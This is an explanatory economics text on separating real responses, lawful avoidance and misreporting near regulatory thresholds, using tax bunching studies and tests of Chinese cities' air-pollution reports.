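# Misreporting and real behaviour change near regulatory thresholds

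## Three ways to stay below a threshold

Many laws set a threshold, a value at which duties, taxes or rewards change. A factory needs a stricter permit once it emits a given tonnage, a firm takes on new duties once its headcount reaches a set figure, and a taxpayer pays a higher rate on income above a given sum. Often the regulated party calculates the number and reports it to the authority, and the reported figures often cluster just on the favourable side of the threshold. This may be because people changed what they do, legally rearranged their affairs, or reported a false figure. Economists have worked on telling these causes apart, mostly with tax data and later with pollution data. The same problem now arises for AI rules that depend on how much computing power a developer reports using to train a model.

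In a hypothetical example, the law requires any plant that emits 100 tons or more of a pollutant in a calendar year to install an expensive filter. One plant emits 0.02 tons for every hour it runs, and its manager plans to run it for 5,200 hours. That would produce 104 tons, but she would much rather report 99.

She could run the plant for 4,950 hours instead. The plant then produces less, its chimney emits 99 tons, and the report is true. This is a real response because the plant's activity has changed.

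She could also keep all 5,200 hours of work and move 250 of them. She could delay the last orders of December until January, which would move 5 tons into next year's count. Or she could send those orders to a sister plant with the same owner and equipment, which has room under its own limit. Both moves are called avoidance, because they are lawful and the report is again true, but just as much pollution goes into the air. The sister plant can take the work every year, but delaying orders quickly gets harder, since next year begins with 5 tons already counted and she would have to push 10 tons forward to get under the limit again.

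Or she could emit 104 tons and report 99. This is misreporting, which is called evasion in the case of taxes.

| What the manager does | The plant's true quantity this year | Change in total emissions | Reported quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs 250 fewer hours | 99 tons | 5 tons less | 99 tons |
| Moves 250 hours to January or to the sister plant | 99 tons | None | 99 tons |
| Writes down a false figure | 104 tons | None | 99 tons |

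The authority receives only the last column. An inspector who measured the chimney's emissions all year would catch the false figure, but would find nothing wrong with a plant that had moved its work. To detect the move, the inspector would have to look at January or at the sister plant.

### Kinks, notches and bunching

A threshold can be a kink or a notch. At a kink, the rate on each further unit changes. In an income-tax system with brackets, for example, someone who earns one krone above a bracket limit pays the higher rate only on that krone. At a notch, the total burden jumps. The invented plant faces a notch because the whole price of the filter falls due at the hundredth ton. A notch gives people just above the line a strong reason to come down below it, while a kink only makes going further less attractive.

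Suppose a thousand such plants send in reports. To see whether the limit affects them, a researcher first estimates the counterfactual distribution, meaning how the reports would be spread if the limit did not exist. Say the estimate puts 40 plants between 95 and 100 tons and 60 between 100 and 110, while the actual reports put 70 and 30 there. The 30 extra reports below the limit are the bunching, and the 30 missing above it are the missing mass. Nobody can observe the counterfactual distribution, so the accuracy of both figures depends on the estimate. Even with a perfect estimate, the researcher would learn only that about 30 plants had reported less than they otherwise would have, not how many of them ran fewer hours.

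### Slemrod's hierarchy

The distinction between these responses comes from the study of tax, and above all from Joel Slemrod, an economist at the University of Michigan. He drew mainly on two American tax reforms. The second, the Tax Reform Act of 1986, cut the top rate of personal income tax from 50 to 28 percent by 1988, and the incomes that rich taxpayers reported rose sharply. Reviewing this evidence in *Tax Systems*, Slemrod (2002) concluded that for the most part these taxpayers had not started to work harder. He describes "a clear hierarchy of behavioral responses". The timing of transactions responds most to tax. Financial and accounting choices come next, including what he calls "renaming". Real activity, such as labour supply, saving and investment, responds least.

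The timing evidence is the most dramatic. The 1986 Act also raised the top tax on capital gains from 20 to 28 percent, starting in January 1987, so anyone with an unrealized gain had a few months to sell at the old rate. *High-Income Families and the Tax Changes of the 1980s* (Slemrod 1996) reports that capital gains were 96.3 percent higher in 1986 than in 1985. For corporate stock, gains in December 1986 were seven times those of December 1985. Later studies that followed the same taxpayers over several years found that this temporary response is much larger than the permanent one, as one would expect if people mostly changed the timing of sales they would have made anyway.

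The best example of the middle tier is the legal form of companies. The 1986 Act put the top personal tax rate below the corporate rate, and American law lets many firms become S corporations, whose profits are taxed as the personal income of their owners. The number of S corporation tax returns more than doubled between 1985 and 1990, while the number of ordinary corporate returns fell by over 450,000 from 1986 to 1990. Among the top 0.5 percent of taxpayers, income from S corporations accounted for about a fifth of the growth in reported income between 1984 and 1990. A firm that changes its tax status moves its profits from one set of tax returns to another, but it can keep making the same products for the same customers.

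This can badly mislead anyone who studies only one set of returns. The economist Martin Feldstein estimated a very large response to the 1986 rate cut from a panel with just 57 taxpayers in the top group. Slemrod found that most of the growth in that group's income came from partnerships and S corporations, and that one taxpayer accounted for 47.5 percent of the growth from these sources. That person's S-corporation income rose from about $5,000 to over $3 million in three years. Slemrod points out that the taxpayer may have owned part of an already large company that switched to S-corporation status, rather than a tiny business that grew very quickly.

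Evasion has never had a settled place in the ranking. *The elasticity of taxable income during the 1990s* (Giertz) describes Slemrod's 1990 version, whose middle tier, "circumvention", covered both evasion and avoidance. *Do Taxes Matter?* (Slemrod 1992) lists misreporting, restructuring and retiming as things that a tax system rewards. The 1995 version had tiers for real behaviour, avoidance and retiming, according to *Shifting and other problems with taxable income elasticity* (Kopczuk 2025), which treats evasion as a separate problem.

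*Tax Avoidance, Evasion, and Administration* (Slemrod and Yitzhaki, 1999) offers a cleaner scheme. Any illegal response is evasion. A lawful response is real if it changes what the taxpayer consumes, and avoidance if it lowers the tax bill without otherwise changing the person's consumption. Retiming is a kind of avoidance here rather than a separate tier. The scheme is easy to apply to the plant if we replace what a person consumes with what the plant makes and emits.

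The ranking itself is harder to apply to other settings. It summarises how Americans responded to tax, mostly in the 1980s, and a bakery with an emissions limit cannot postpone December's baking until January. Where misreporting would rank depends heavily on who else sees the reported number. In the 1988 American audits that Slemrod and Yitzhaki cite, people reported 99.5 percent of their wages, which employers also report to the tax authority, but only 41.4 percent of their self-employment income.

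### The Danish payroll records

Researchers usually see only one income figure per taxpayer per year, so they can't distinguish income moved between years from extra income. In Denmark such shifts are easier to see, because since 2008 employers have had to report each employee's pay to the tax authority every month. Kreiner, Leth-Petersen and Skov used these records in *Tax Reforms and Intertemporal Shifting of Wage Income* (2016) to study a reform that cut the top marginal tax rate on wages from about 63 to 56 percent. Parliament passed the reform in May 2009, and it took effect on 1 January 2010. Danish law let employers pay wages up to six months after the work was done, so a well-paid employee whose employer agreed could work in December, be paid in January and keep about an extra 7 percent of the pay.

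The study compared 219,179 private-sector employees who earned more than 35,000 kroner a month in 2008 with a group just below them, for whom the reform changed very little. Relative to that group, the high earners' pay was 3 percent lower in November 2009 and 5 percent lower in December, then 9 percent higher in January. Nothing similar happened a year later. The study also looked for individuals whose pay was less than half its 2008 level in December and more than 50 percent above that level in January. About 2.7 percent of the high earners fit this pattern because of the reform.

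These few people account for about half of what looks like a response to the tax cut, and pay in the months around New Year accounts for nearly all of it. Economists measure such a response with the elasticity of taxable income, which is the percentage by which reported income rises when the share of an extra krone that people keep rises by 1 percent. The reform raised that share by 18 percent for the high earners and 2 percent for the comparison group. Comparing 2009 with 2010 in the ordinary way, Kreiner and colleagues got an elasticity of 0.1, which means that the high earners' reported pay grew about 1.6 percent more than the other group's. They then took out the shifting in stages:

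| Data used | Estimated elasticity |
|---|---|
| All employees, all months | 0.10 |
| Without the roughly 9,000 people who fit the shifting pattern | 0.05 |
| All employees, without December 2009 and January 2010 | 0.03 |
| All employees, also without November 2009 | 0.01 (not statistically different from zero) |

For the best-paid 1 percent the ordinary estimate was 0.25, and shifting explains all of that too.

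It's unlikely that these people worked less in December and more in January. Fewer than one in twenty moved any income, and those who did moved very large amounts, which looks much more like postponed pay than a change in working hours. False figures are also unlikely, since the employer files the report and evasion on Danish wages is very small. The study can't rule out a slow real response. If someone trained for a better job because of the lower tax rate, the effect would not show up by the end of 2010.

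Surprisingly few people took the money. In a telephone survey, only 17 percent of the high earners knew that being paid after New Year was both legal and better for them. The study found no shifting among public employees, and much more in small firms than in large ones. So people and firms with a strong incentive to respond to a rule may not respond at all, and a lack of bunching doesn't prove that a threshold costs them nothing.

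### Borderline acts

The Danish employees were avoiding tax. In the United States, the same thing would have been evasion, because the law there forbids it. Whether an act is avoidance or evasion thus depends partly on the country. Slemrod and Yitzhaki acknowledge many gray areas. They also quote another definition that helps with some of them, from the economist John Kay, under which evasion conceals or misrepresents the facts, while avoidance admits the facts and arranges them cleverly.

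Suppose the plant's manager cools the air around the monitor so that it records less pollution than the chimney gives off. She can truthfully say that she copied the reading down correctly, but the reading itself is false. This is misreporting because the rule is about emissions, and the reported quantity no longer matches the true one. Officials in China have been caught tampering with air monitors in similar ways.

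Choosing a favourable estimation method is harder to classify. Many plants don't measure their emissions, but estimate them by multiplying the fuel they burn by a standard factor. If the rules allow two factors, and one gives 104 tons while the other gives 98, picking the second is lawful and done openly, which makes it avoidance in Kay's sense. Yet if 104 is closer to the truth, the reported figure is wrong, and the air is no cleaner than if the manager had made the number up. The surer she is that the method doesn't fit her plant, the closer her choice comes to misreporting. Often nobody knows the plant's true emissions well enough to judge whether the method fits.

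A plant can also cut its emissions only when someone is measuring. Suppose an inspector samples emissions every Tuesday and scales the result up to a full year. If the plant cuts its Tuesday emissions from a rate of 104 tons a year to 99, the inspector's estimate is 99 tons. The true total falls by only a seventh of the 5-ton difference, to about 103.3 tons. The plant has reduced its emissions by about 0.7 tons, and the estimate is about 4.3 tons too low.

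Changes in the timing of deaths can be hard to classify. Slemrod reports some evidence that the timing responds slightly to changes in estate tax, but adds that part of this may be a change in the *reported* date of death.

### Why the difference matters to a regulator

Kopczuk, crediting Feldstein, sets out a serious argument that sorting these responses is unnecessary. Suppose the tax rate is 40 percent. A taxpayer will pay an accountant up to 40 cents to remove a dollar from his taxable income. He will also cut back on work until giving up the last dollar of income leaves him 40 cents worse off, before counting the tax he saves. At the margin, each dollar that disappears from the tax return therefore costs him 40 cents and costs the treasury 40 cents, whichever method he used. On this argument, one can judge how wasteful the tax is from how much reported income falls, without knowing why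 it falls.

As Kopczuk says, the argument doesn't always hold. The income may reappear in another year or under another tax, as it did with the S corporations. Fines for evasion bring revenue back, while catching evaders costs money. The argument also fails when the taxpayer's choice affects other people, because then it matters which choice he made. An emissions limit is entirely a case of this last kind, since its purpose is to limit pollution rather than raise revenue. Of the manager's options, only running fewer hours keeps the 5 tons out of the air.

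The remedies also differ. If plants bunch below the limit because they really emit less, the rule is working, though the notch may be stopping useful plants from growing. The regulator could move the limit or phase the duty in gradually. If plants bunch by moving work around, their reports are true, so more inspectors will not help. The regulator has to change how it counts, for instance by using a rolling twelve-month total or by adding together plants with the same owner. If plants report false figures, the regulator needs audits, penalties or a second source for the number. The second source can matter most. The American tax authority audits only about 1 percent of returns, but Slemrod (2015), in *Tax Administration and Tax Systems*, puts the chance of catching someone who understates his wages at close to 99 percent, because the employer has reported them too.

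These remedies also interact, because people have less reason to change their real behaviour when avoidance is easy. In *A General Model of the Behavioral Response to Taxation*, Slemrod works out an extreme case in which the cost of avoiding tax depends only on the income a person reports. Tax then affects how much people work only by making them poorer. Similarly, the plant's manager has no reason to give up 250 hours of production as long as she can write down 99 without risk or effort. If inspectors make the false figure too risky, she'll turn to the next easiest option, which may well be the sister plant.

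## What theory predicts for real changes and for false reports

### Bunching at a kink

Economists usually study bunching to measure how strongly people respond to a tax. Saez (1999), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, worked out how many taxpayers should bunch at a kink.

Suppose an income tax is 30 percent up to 100,000 dollars and 40 percent on every dollar above that. Who responds to the higher rate depends on what people would earn if the 30 percent rate applied to all income. Someone who would earn 80,000 dollars has no reason to change when the 40 percent rate comes in. Someone who would earn 120,000 now keeps 60 cents of her last dollar instead of 70, so she works a little less. If her elasticity of taxable income is 0.2, her income falls by about 3 percent, to 116,400.

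If someone who would earn 102,000 cut her earnings by 3 percent, she would earn about 98,900. The rate there is still 30 percent, and at that rate she would rather earn more, so she stops at exactly 100,000. So does everyone else who would have earned a little over 100,000, up to the person who would earn exactly 100,000 after a 3 percent cut.

To write this down, let K be the income at the kink, t₁ and t₂ the tax rates below and above it, and e the elasticity. Let d be the width of the band of incomes above K from which people come down to the line. Then

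(K + d) / K = ((1 − t₁) / (1 − t₂))ᵉ

In the example the right-hand side is (0.7 / 0.6) to the power 0.2, or 1.0313, so d is about 3,130 dollars. A common shortcut with logarithms gives 3,080. If h is the number of taxpayers per dollar of income who would have been in the band without the kink, the number who bunch is

B = h × d

With 400 taxpayers for every 1,000 dollars of income, about 1,250 people bunch. Researchers work in the other direction: they count the bunchers, estimate h, divide the count by h to get d, and solve for e.

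Saez examined American tax returns from 1979 to 1994. He found clear bunching only at the income where people begin to owe tax, and almost none at the higher income where the rate jumped from 15 to 28 percent.

### Adding concealment

The formula also works if nobody earns less, because e is the elasticity of reported income. Suppose 0.05 of the 0.2 comes from working less and 0.15 from hiding more. The person at the top of the band, who would have reported 103,130 dollars, now earns about 790 less, hides about 2,340 more, and reports 100,000. An honest taxpayer in the same position with a real elasticity of 0.2 would also report 100,000, but by earning 3,130 less. In both cases the tax authority receives about 1,250 extra returns at 100,000, as it would with any other split that adds up to 0.2.

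A simple model shows what determines the split. In Chetty (2008), in *Is the Taxable Income Elasticity Sufficient to Calculate Deadweight Loss?*, a taxpayer chooses both how much to earn and how much of it to hide. She earns until the effort behind the last dollar is worth as much to her as the share of it she keeps. Hiding a dollar saves her the tax on it, but it has costs of its own. She may have to deal in cash or pay for an offshore account, and if the authority catches her she owes the tax plus a fine. She hides income until

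cost of hiding one more dollar + expected penalty for hiding one more dollar = tax rate

If the chance of detection were fixed, a taxpayer would often hide all her income. Suppose she has a 10 percent chance of being caught, and the fine equals the unpaid tax. Hiding a dollar taxed at 40 percent then saves her 40 cents and costs her an expected 8 cents in back tax and fines. Chetty therefore assumes that the expected penalty grows faster than the hidden amount, for instance because a large gap between true and reported income is easier to spot.

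Suppose the total cost of hiding another dollar rises by one cent for every 234 dollars already hidden. A taxpayer then hides 7,020 dollars at a rate of 30 percent and 9,360 at 40 percent, which gives the extra 2,340 in the example. Someone slightly over the kink hides just enough to report 100,000 and stops, because hiding another dollar would save her only 30 cents.

If better detection makes that cost rise twice as fast, the higher rate leads people to hide only 1,170 dollars more. The reporting elasticity falls from 0.15 to about 0.075, so the bunching shrinks even though the tax rates haven't changed. People well above the kink still keep 60 cents of each extra dollar they earn and declare, so their real elasticity stays at 0.05.

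### Notches

Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, studied the notches in Pakistan's income tax, where anyone who crossed a bracket limit paid a higher rate on their whole income. Imagine a rate of 10 percent for people who earn up to 100,000 and 12 percent for people who earn more. Someone with 100,000 keeps 90,000, while someone with 102,000 keeps only 89,760. Up to an income of about 102,270, people could have more money for less work by coming down to the line. Kleven and Waseem call this the strictly dominated region. Its width is

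(t₂ − t₁) × K / (1 − t₂)

In a range of incomes just above a notch, people take home less than they would at the threshold. Well-informed people who could freely adjust their income would leave this range empty, whatever their tastes. So a notch, unlike a kink, can produce bunching even when the elasticity is zero. People with higher incomes may also reduce them if they value the time they save more than the money they lose, so the missing mass usually extends above this range.

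In Pakistan, about 90 percent of the wage earners in the region stayed there, as did 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed. Many seem not to have understood the rule, and others presumably couldn't adjust. Kleven and Waseem use these shares to correct their estimates. If only one wage earner in ten responds where everyone should, bunching would be ten times as large without these obstacles. This correction is probably too small, because people further above the threshold gain less by moving and so have even less reason to try. The same correction isn't possible at a kink, because a weak response there looks the same as a strong one limited by obstacles.

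Even after the correction, the elasticities were only about 0.1 to 0.3 for the self-employed and smaller for wage earners. A large cluster of reports below a notch can therefore come from people who are not very sensitive to tax.

A wide gap above the limit also means only that some way of getting under it is cheap, whether that is cutting emissions or misreporting them. If the filter costs the plant in the earlier example 60,000 dollars a year and each ton of avoided emissions costs 10,000 in lost profit, honest managers will cut emissions to the limit from up to 6 tons above it. If a false figure costs an expected 2,000 dollars per hidden ton, dishonest managers will report emissions at the limit when the true figure is up to 30 tons above it.

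### The Blomquist critique

These calculations require h, which researchers have to take from an estimated counterfactual distribution. This is a serious problem for a kink. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* that for any positive elasticity, some distribution of people's tastes for work will reproduce the observed incomes exactly, both at the line and on either side of it.

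In the example, an elasticity of 0.2 and 400 people per 1,000 dollars give 1,250 bunchers, but so do an elasticity of 0.1 and about 800 people per 1,000 dollars, or an elasticity of 0.4 and about 200. The number of bunchers gives only one equation for two unknowns, the elasticity and the number of people per 1,000 dollars. Saez's method fills the gap in the income distribution with a straight line, and a popular alternative extends a curve fitted to incomes further away, but the data can't confirm either guess.

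Defenders say that a small kink affects only a narrow band, in which any smooth distribution is nearly straight. Blomquist and colleagues reply that this argument is circular, because the width of the band depends on the elasticity the researcher is trying to find. They accept that a spike at a kink shows *some* response if incomes would otherwise have been spread continuously.

They also showed how much the guess can matter, using tax returns from American married couples in the 1960s. They assumed only that the hidden part of the distribution stays between its heights at the two edges of the gap. Because real bunching is spread out, they also had to decide how many dollars on each side of the kink to leave out when estimating the rest:

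| Incomes left out on each side | Elasticity by Saez's method | Range under the weaker assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 dollars | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.14 |
| 2,000 dollars | 0.16 | 0 to 0.39 |
| 4,000 dollars | 0.39 | 0 to 1.52 |

Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2021), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, agree about kinks but prove that a notch can identify the elasticity, because the size of the notch determines how wide an interval people leave empty above the line. Blomquist and colleagues answer that this result depends on a particular formula for people's preferences and that real data rarely contain an empty interval. The Pakistani figures support the second objection.

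Most other replies to the critique give a range of estimates or use outside information. For kinks, Bertanha and colleagues limit how steep the hidden distribution can be. For self-employed married Americans near a kink in a tax credit for low earners, the standard method gives an elasticity of 0.77, while theirs gives a lower bound of 0.48. Adding household data from the tax returns gives an estimate of 0.55. The choice of assumption made little difference for unmarried self-employed people, so the critique doesn't invalidate every estimate.

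Goff (2022), in *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches*, assumes that the hidden distribution doesn't rise or fall too abruptly, and checks this assumption against a distribution without the threshold, such as incomes before a reform. The assumption usually held in 27 published bunching studies. Most of the violations involved quantities other than money, so these methods may be less reliable for emissions or headcount. *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* (2024) instead estimates the hidden distribution using a group that doesn't face the kink. This works if the affected group has no bump of its own in the hidden interval.

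Huang (2026) shows in *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* that studying smaller kinks doesn't solve the identification problem. A smaller kink hides less of the distribution, but it also produces fewer bunchers, so chance matters more. People who would report exactly the threshold figure anyway make this worse, because they add noise and reveal nothing about the policy.

### Does concealment waste anything?

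Feldstein argued for ignoring how people lower their reported income because, at the margin, each dollar of reduction costs the taxpayer the same. Chetty points out that a cost to the taxpayer need not be a cost to society. A fine, for example, only moves money to the treasury. But if a shop refuses cards to keep its sales off the books, its customers lose a convenience and nobody gains from their loss.

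Let m be the share of the cost of hiding the last dollar that uses up resources in this way, with the rest being fines and other transfers. When true and reported incomes are close, the waste from a small tax rise is roughly proportional to

m × (elasticity of reported income) + (1 − m) × (elasticity of true income)

With the example's elasticities of 0.20 and 0.05, this gives 0.20 if all of the cost is waste and 0.05 if none is. At a tax rate of 40 percent, the last hidden dollar costs the taxpayer 40 cents. If 4 of those cents are waste, m is 0.1 and the result is 0.065, about a third of what Feldstein's formula gives.

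Chetty thinks the wasted share is often small. Judging by card fees, dealing in cash costs a business about 2 to 4 percent of each sale, and holding a million dollars in an offshore account costs about 0.2 percent. But someone who buys a bigger house only for the tax deduction may waste the full 40 cents. These are rough average costs, while the formula uses the cost of the *last* dollar hidden, which could be much higher. Better evidence comes from Russia, where a 2001 tax reform changed reported incomes a lot and consumption very little. If people had been spending heavily on concealment, their consumption should have changed more.

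Even wasteless concealment costs the treasury revenue, so a government that sets tax rates still needs to know how far reported income falls.

### Humps and jumps

The *shape* of the bunching can help to separate real changes from false reports. A manager who cuts her plant's emissions honestly controls the hours it runs, but she doesn't fully control the tons. The quality of the fuel or a faulty burner can push the year's total up or down after she has made her plans. So the true quantity Z is a target X plus an error u that she can't foresee:

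Z = X + u

If the errors have a smooth density f, the density of true quantities at any value z is the average of f(z − X) over all the plants' targets X, and an average of smooth curves is smooth. Even if every manager aims at the same figure, the totals spread out into a hump, with no jump at the threshold or anywhere else. Saez derived the same result for incomes. He found humps in his data but no piles at exact values, and concluded that very few Americans could control their taxable income precisely.

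At a kink, the hump sits around the limit. At a notch, overshooting is expensive, so a careful manager leaves a margin and most of the hump lies below the limit. Suppose 3,000 plants face the 100-ton limit, all aim for 97 tons, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 tons. About 68 plants will exceed the limit by chance. About 12 will land in the last tenth of a ton below it and about 10 in the first tenth above it. As these intervals narrow, the number of plants per ton becomes equal on both sides of the limit.

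A manager who is willing to lie can wait until the year is over, see that her plant emitted 100.05 tons, and report 99.95. If six of the ten managers just above the 100-ton threshold do this, four reports remain there, against 18 just below. The gap persists however narrow the ranges compared on each side. If a share q of the parties just above a threshold report a figure below it, the density of reports just above is (1 − q) times the true density, while the density just below is at least the true density. The jump remains even if the liars scatter their false figures between 90 and 99 tons to look less suspicious, because their true figures are still missing from just above the threshold. Researchers use discontinuity tests to look for this jump, and have applied them to Chinese air-quality data. The economist Justin McCrary devised the best-known test.

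A smooth distribution doesn't prove that the reports are honest. If every plant understates its emissions by 5 percent, all the reports are false, but the distribution has no jump at the threshold.

Honest behaviour can also produce a jump when the party can set the true quantity exactly. An employer with 49 workers can avoid a rule that starts at 50 by not hiring another. Under the US Clean Air Act, some duties depend on a plant's potential to emit, which is the most it could emit given its design and its permit limits. An owner who accepts a permit limit of 99 tons therefore sets the plant's potential to emit at exactly 99 tons. Wages may be another case. Kleven and Waseem found sharp bunching among Pakistani wage earners. When they compared taxable income with the wages that employers reported, about two-thirds of the response appeared to be real.

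Real changes can produce a sharp drop in reports just above the line even when people have imperfect control. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2024) models people who choose among a limited set of incomes, such as a few job offers. They usually can't hit the line exactly, but they know what each offer pays and can turn down one that falls just above a notch. Reports then thin out sharply above the line although nobody lies. The smooth hump therefore appears only if errors arrive too late for the party to correct. A plant with a live emissions meter could avoid such errors by shutting down on 28 December at 99.9 tons, and its report would be true.

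Lawful accounting can give firms the same control over the number they report. In South African tax records, Anagol and colleagues found that small firms with paid tax practitioners gather more tightly around kinks in the tax schedule than other firms do. The practitioners may be helping clients to time their expenses or to invent them, and we can't tell which from the tightness alone. Before an auditor treats a jump as a sign of lying, she needs to know how precisely an honest party could have hit the number.

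### Predictions beyond the shape

Real responses should usually build up more slowly than false reports, because a manager can falsify a figure on the day she files, while a real cut may mean new equipment or fewer staff. But timing is weak evidence on its own, since people can be slow to learn how to hide income as well as slow to change their work. Saez found more bunching at the lowest American kink in 1994 than in 1988, soon after a big reform, and either kind of delay could explain the increase.

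Data on inputs are more useful for telling real reductions from false reports, because a plant that emits less by running less also burns less fuel and buys less raw material. Those purchases move to a sister plant or to January if the manager moved the work there, but they don't change if she only altered the reported figure.

Better measurement may be the best way to distinguish real changes from false reports. A reliable meter raises falsely low reports towards the true figure without changing accurate ones. Some managers who would have lied will then cut emissions instead, so the drop in the number of reports below the threshold can understate how many were false.

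| | Real change | Lawful rearrangement | False report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of response | Usually gradual | Fast for timing, slower for changes of ownership | Possible at the next report |
| Fuel, labour and other inputs | Fall along with the reported quantity | Move to another period or owner | Do not fall |
| Effect of measuring the quantity better | Reports stay below the line | Reports stay below the line | Reports rise towards the truth, unless the party now makes a real cut |

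## Evidence from the distribution of reported numbers

Real efforts to stay under a limit should produce a smooth hump in the distribution of reported numbers, while false reports can produce a sudden jump at the limit. Economists have looked for such jumps most thoroughly in the air-pollution figures that Chinese cities reported between 2001 and 2010.

### Blue-sky days

Each city measured sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide and PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across). It averaged each pollutant over 24 hours and across its monitoring stations, converted each average into an index from 0 to 500, and published the highest of the three indices. A day with a published index of 100 or less counted as a "blue-sky day".

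The central government graded 113 cities on their environment every year, and the grade counted in the assessment of local officials. Air quality carried 20 points, a fifth of the grade. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, give the formula for 2006 to 2010. If p is the percentage of blue-sky days in the year, then

points = 20 × (p − 30) / 55

A city with more than 85 percent blue-sky days got the full 20 points, and a city with less than 30 percent got none. In between, each additional blue-sky day added about a tenth of a point. This created a small notch each day, because a day with an index of 100 counted as much as a day with an index of 20, while a day with an index of 101 did not count at all. Cities could also win a "model city" award, which required 80 percent blue-sky days from 2003 and 85 percent from 2007.

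The city governments collected the figures themselves, and the central ministry couldn't realistically check every one.

### Counting days on either side of 100

In *Seeing Through the Smog*, the American environmental consultant Steven Andrews counted the days on which each city reported an index just within the limit of 100 (96 to 100) and just over it (101 to 105). Without interference, the two counts should be about equal. In 2007, Chengdu reported 52 days just within the limit and none just over it, although it reported 46 days above 105. The counts for Xian were 48 and 0.

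If each of Chengdu's 52 days were equally likely to fall above or below the threshold, the probability of all 52 falling below it would be about 1 in 4.5 quadrillion. Pollution levels are similar from one day to the next, so the true odds are less extreme, but luck is still not a plausible explanation.

Chengdu topped a list of the 30 most lopsided results from dozens of cities over seven years, so it isn't typical. The changes within cities are more informative. Several of the worst cases had looked normal when daily reporting began:

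| City | Early year: days at 96–100 and 101–105 | Later year: days at 96–100 and 101–105 |
|---|---|---|
| Xian | 21 and 20 (2000) | 48 and 0 (2007) |
| Shenyang | 16 and 12 (2000) | 77 and 1 (2003) |
| Tianjin | 26 and 19 (2001) | 28 and 1 (2002) |
| Beijing | 12 and 12 (2001) | 57 and 5 (2007) |

Beijing's government had denied Andrews's earlier allegations, according to Time's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers*. It's not clear how the city arrived at its figures. The imbalance disappeared when Andrews recalculated the city index from the stations that Beijing had used in earlier years, so the choice of stations may have contributed to it. But the imbalance also appeared at individual stations, which had their own targets from 2004. Their 2007 records contained 191 readings of exactly 100 and none of 101.

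### The McCrary test

Comparing two five-point ranges is a little crude because high readings are rarer than middling ones, so even cities that reported honestly would record slightly fewer days just above 100 than just below. The test Justin McCrary published in 2008 allows for this slope by estimating the height of the distribution at the threshold twice, once from the readings below it and once from those above.

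An invented city with ten years of daily PM10 readings can illustrate Ghanem and Zhang's version of the test. The threshold is 150 micrograms of PM10 per cubic metre of air, which corresponds to an index of 100.

1. Sort the readings into narrow bins, with the threshold at the edge of a bin so that no bin mixes readings from both sides. The bin width is 2σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the readings and n is their number. With 3,650 readings and a standard deviation of 60 micrograms, that is about 2 micrograms.
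2. Fit a straight line to the heights of the bins below the threshold. The nearest bins get the most weight, and bins further away than a distance h get none. Ghanem and Zhang mainly set h at 15 bin widths, which is 30 micrograms here. Fit another line to the bins above the threshold.
3. Extend both lines to the threshold and read off their heights. Suppose the line from below gives 8 days per microgram and the line from above gives 4.
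4. Subtract the logarithms: ln 4 − ln 8 = −0.69. Without a jump, the result would be close to zero.
5. Divide by the standard error, which is the square root of (24/5) × (1/h) × (1/4 + 1/8), or 0.245. This gives −2.8. An honest city would score below −1.645 only about one time in twenty, so this city fails.

The score depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the jump. With a tenth as many readings and the same h, the same halving at the line would score only −0.9, and the city would pass. A pass is therefore weak evidence of honesty when there are few reports. Ghanem and Zhang warn that a more extreme score means stronger evidence of a jump, not necessarily more falsification.

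The test also needs a quantity whose distribution would be smooth under honest reporting. Pollutant concentrations should meet this condition, but the index doesn't, because one index point covers a wider range of concentrations on some parts of the scale than on others. For sulphur dioxide, one point covers 2 micrograms just below 100 and 6.5 micrograms just above it. Honest index readings would therefore be more than three times as dense just above 100 as just below it, which can hide a drop caused by misreporting. Ghanem and Zhang found that 19 cities failed the test on sulphur dioxide concentrations, but only four failed it on the index.

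PM10 is safer, since an index point covers 2 micrograms on both sides of 100, and the two methods gave similar results (52 cities and 50). But the PM10 scale changes at an index of 50, from 1 microgram per point to 2. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2013) counted 1,408 days with an index of 50 and 2,034 with an index of 51. The change of scale could produce that jump even if every city reported honestly.

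### Jumps and targets in 37 cities

Chen and colleagues studied 37 large cities from June 2000 to October 2009. The cities reported 1,005 days at exactly 100 and 509 at 101. Only the index was public, so for days when PM10 was the main pollutant, Chen and colleagues worked back from the index to the concentration and ran the McCrary test on that. Their results, turned into ratios, are:

| Reports | Density just above the line, as a share of the density just below |
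|---|---|
| All | 53 percent |
| 2000–2002 | 60 percent |
| 2003–2006 | 50 percent |
| 2007–2009 | 52 percent |
| Model cities, from the year before the award | 43 percent |
| All other reports | 58 percent |

The jump grew after the 2003 target and was larger in model cities, as one would expect if officials were trying to raise their count of blue-sky days. But most of the jump existed before the target, so the award can't be the main cause.

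Chen and colleagues also measured the pressure on a city late in the year by dividing the number of blue-sky days it still needed on 30 September by the number of days left. In the year a city won the award, needing 60 percent of the remaining days rather than 10 percent made it 6.2 percentage points more likely to report a PM10 value of 140 to 150 on a given day, and 3.0 points less likely to report 151 to 160. That drop is larger than the average chance of such a report, which was 2.3 percent, so the sizes of these estimates can't be taken literally. Their opposite directions are still informative, because cleaner air throughout the quarter would have reduced the number of days in both ranges, which lie in the upper tail of the distribution.

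Chen and colleagues reasoned that if cities had really kept their pollution just under the limit, other measures of the air should show a jump there too. They used satellite measurements of particles in the atmosphere and visibility readings from the weather service, whose staff had nothing to gain from blue-sky days. The satellite data had no jump. The visibility data had many, but these occurred at whole kilometres, especially multiples of five, and were no more pronounced on days with an index near 100.

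The satellite check is limited because satellite readings follow ground-level PM10 only loosely, and this noise would blur even a genuine jump. A better reason to doubt that cities could control PM10 so precisely is that the reported figure was an average over many stations and 24 hours, and wind, rain and humidity account for a large part of the variation. A city can close factories and expect cleaner air, but it can't control whether the average comes out at 149 or 151.

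The reports still contained real information. Allowing for weather, a 10 percent higher index was associated with about 4 percent lower visibility and about 4 percent higher satellite readings. These relationships didn't weaken near 100, although Chen and colleagues had expected them to if cities were falsifying figures there. But reporting 99 instead of 104 lowers the index by only 5 percent, which corresponds to a 2 percent difference in visibility, probably too small to detect in such noisy data.

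### Ghanem and Zhang's 113 cities

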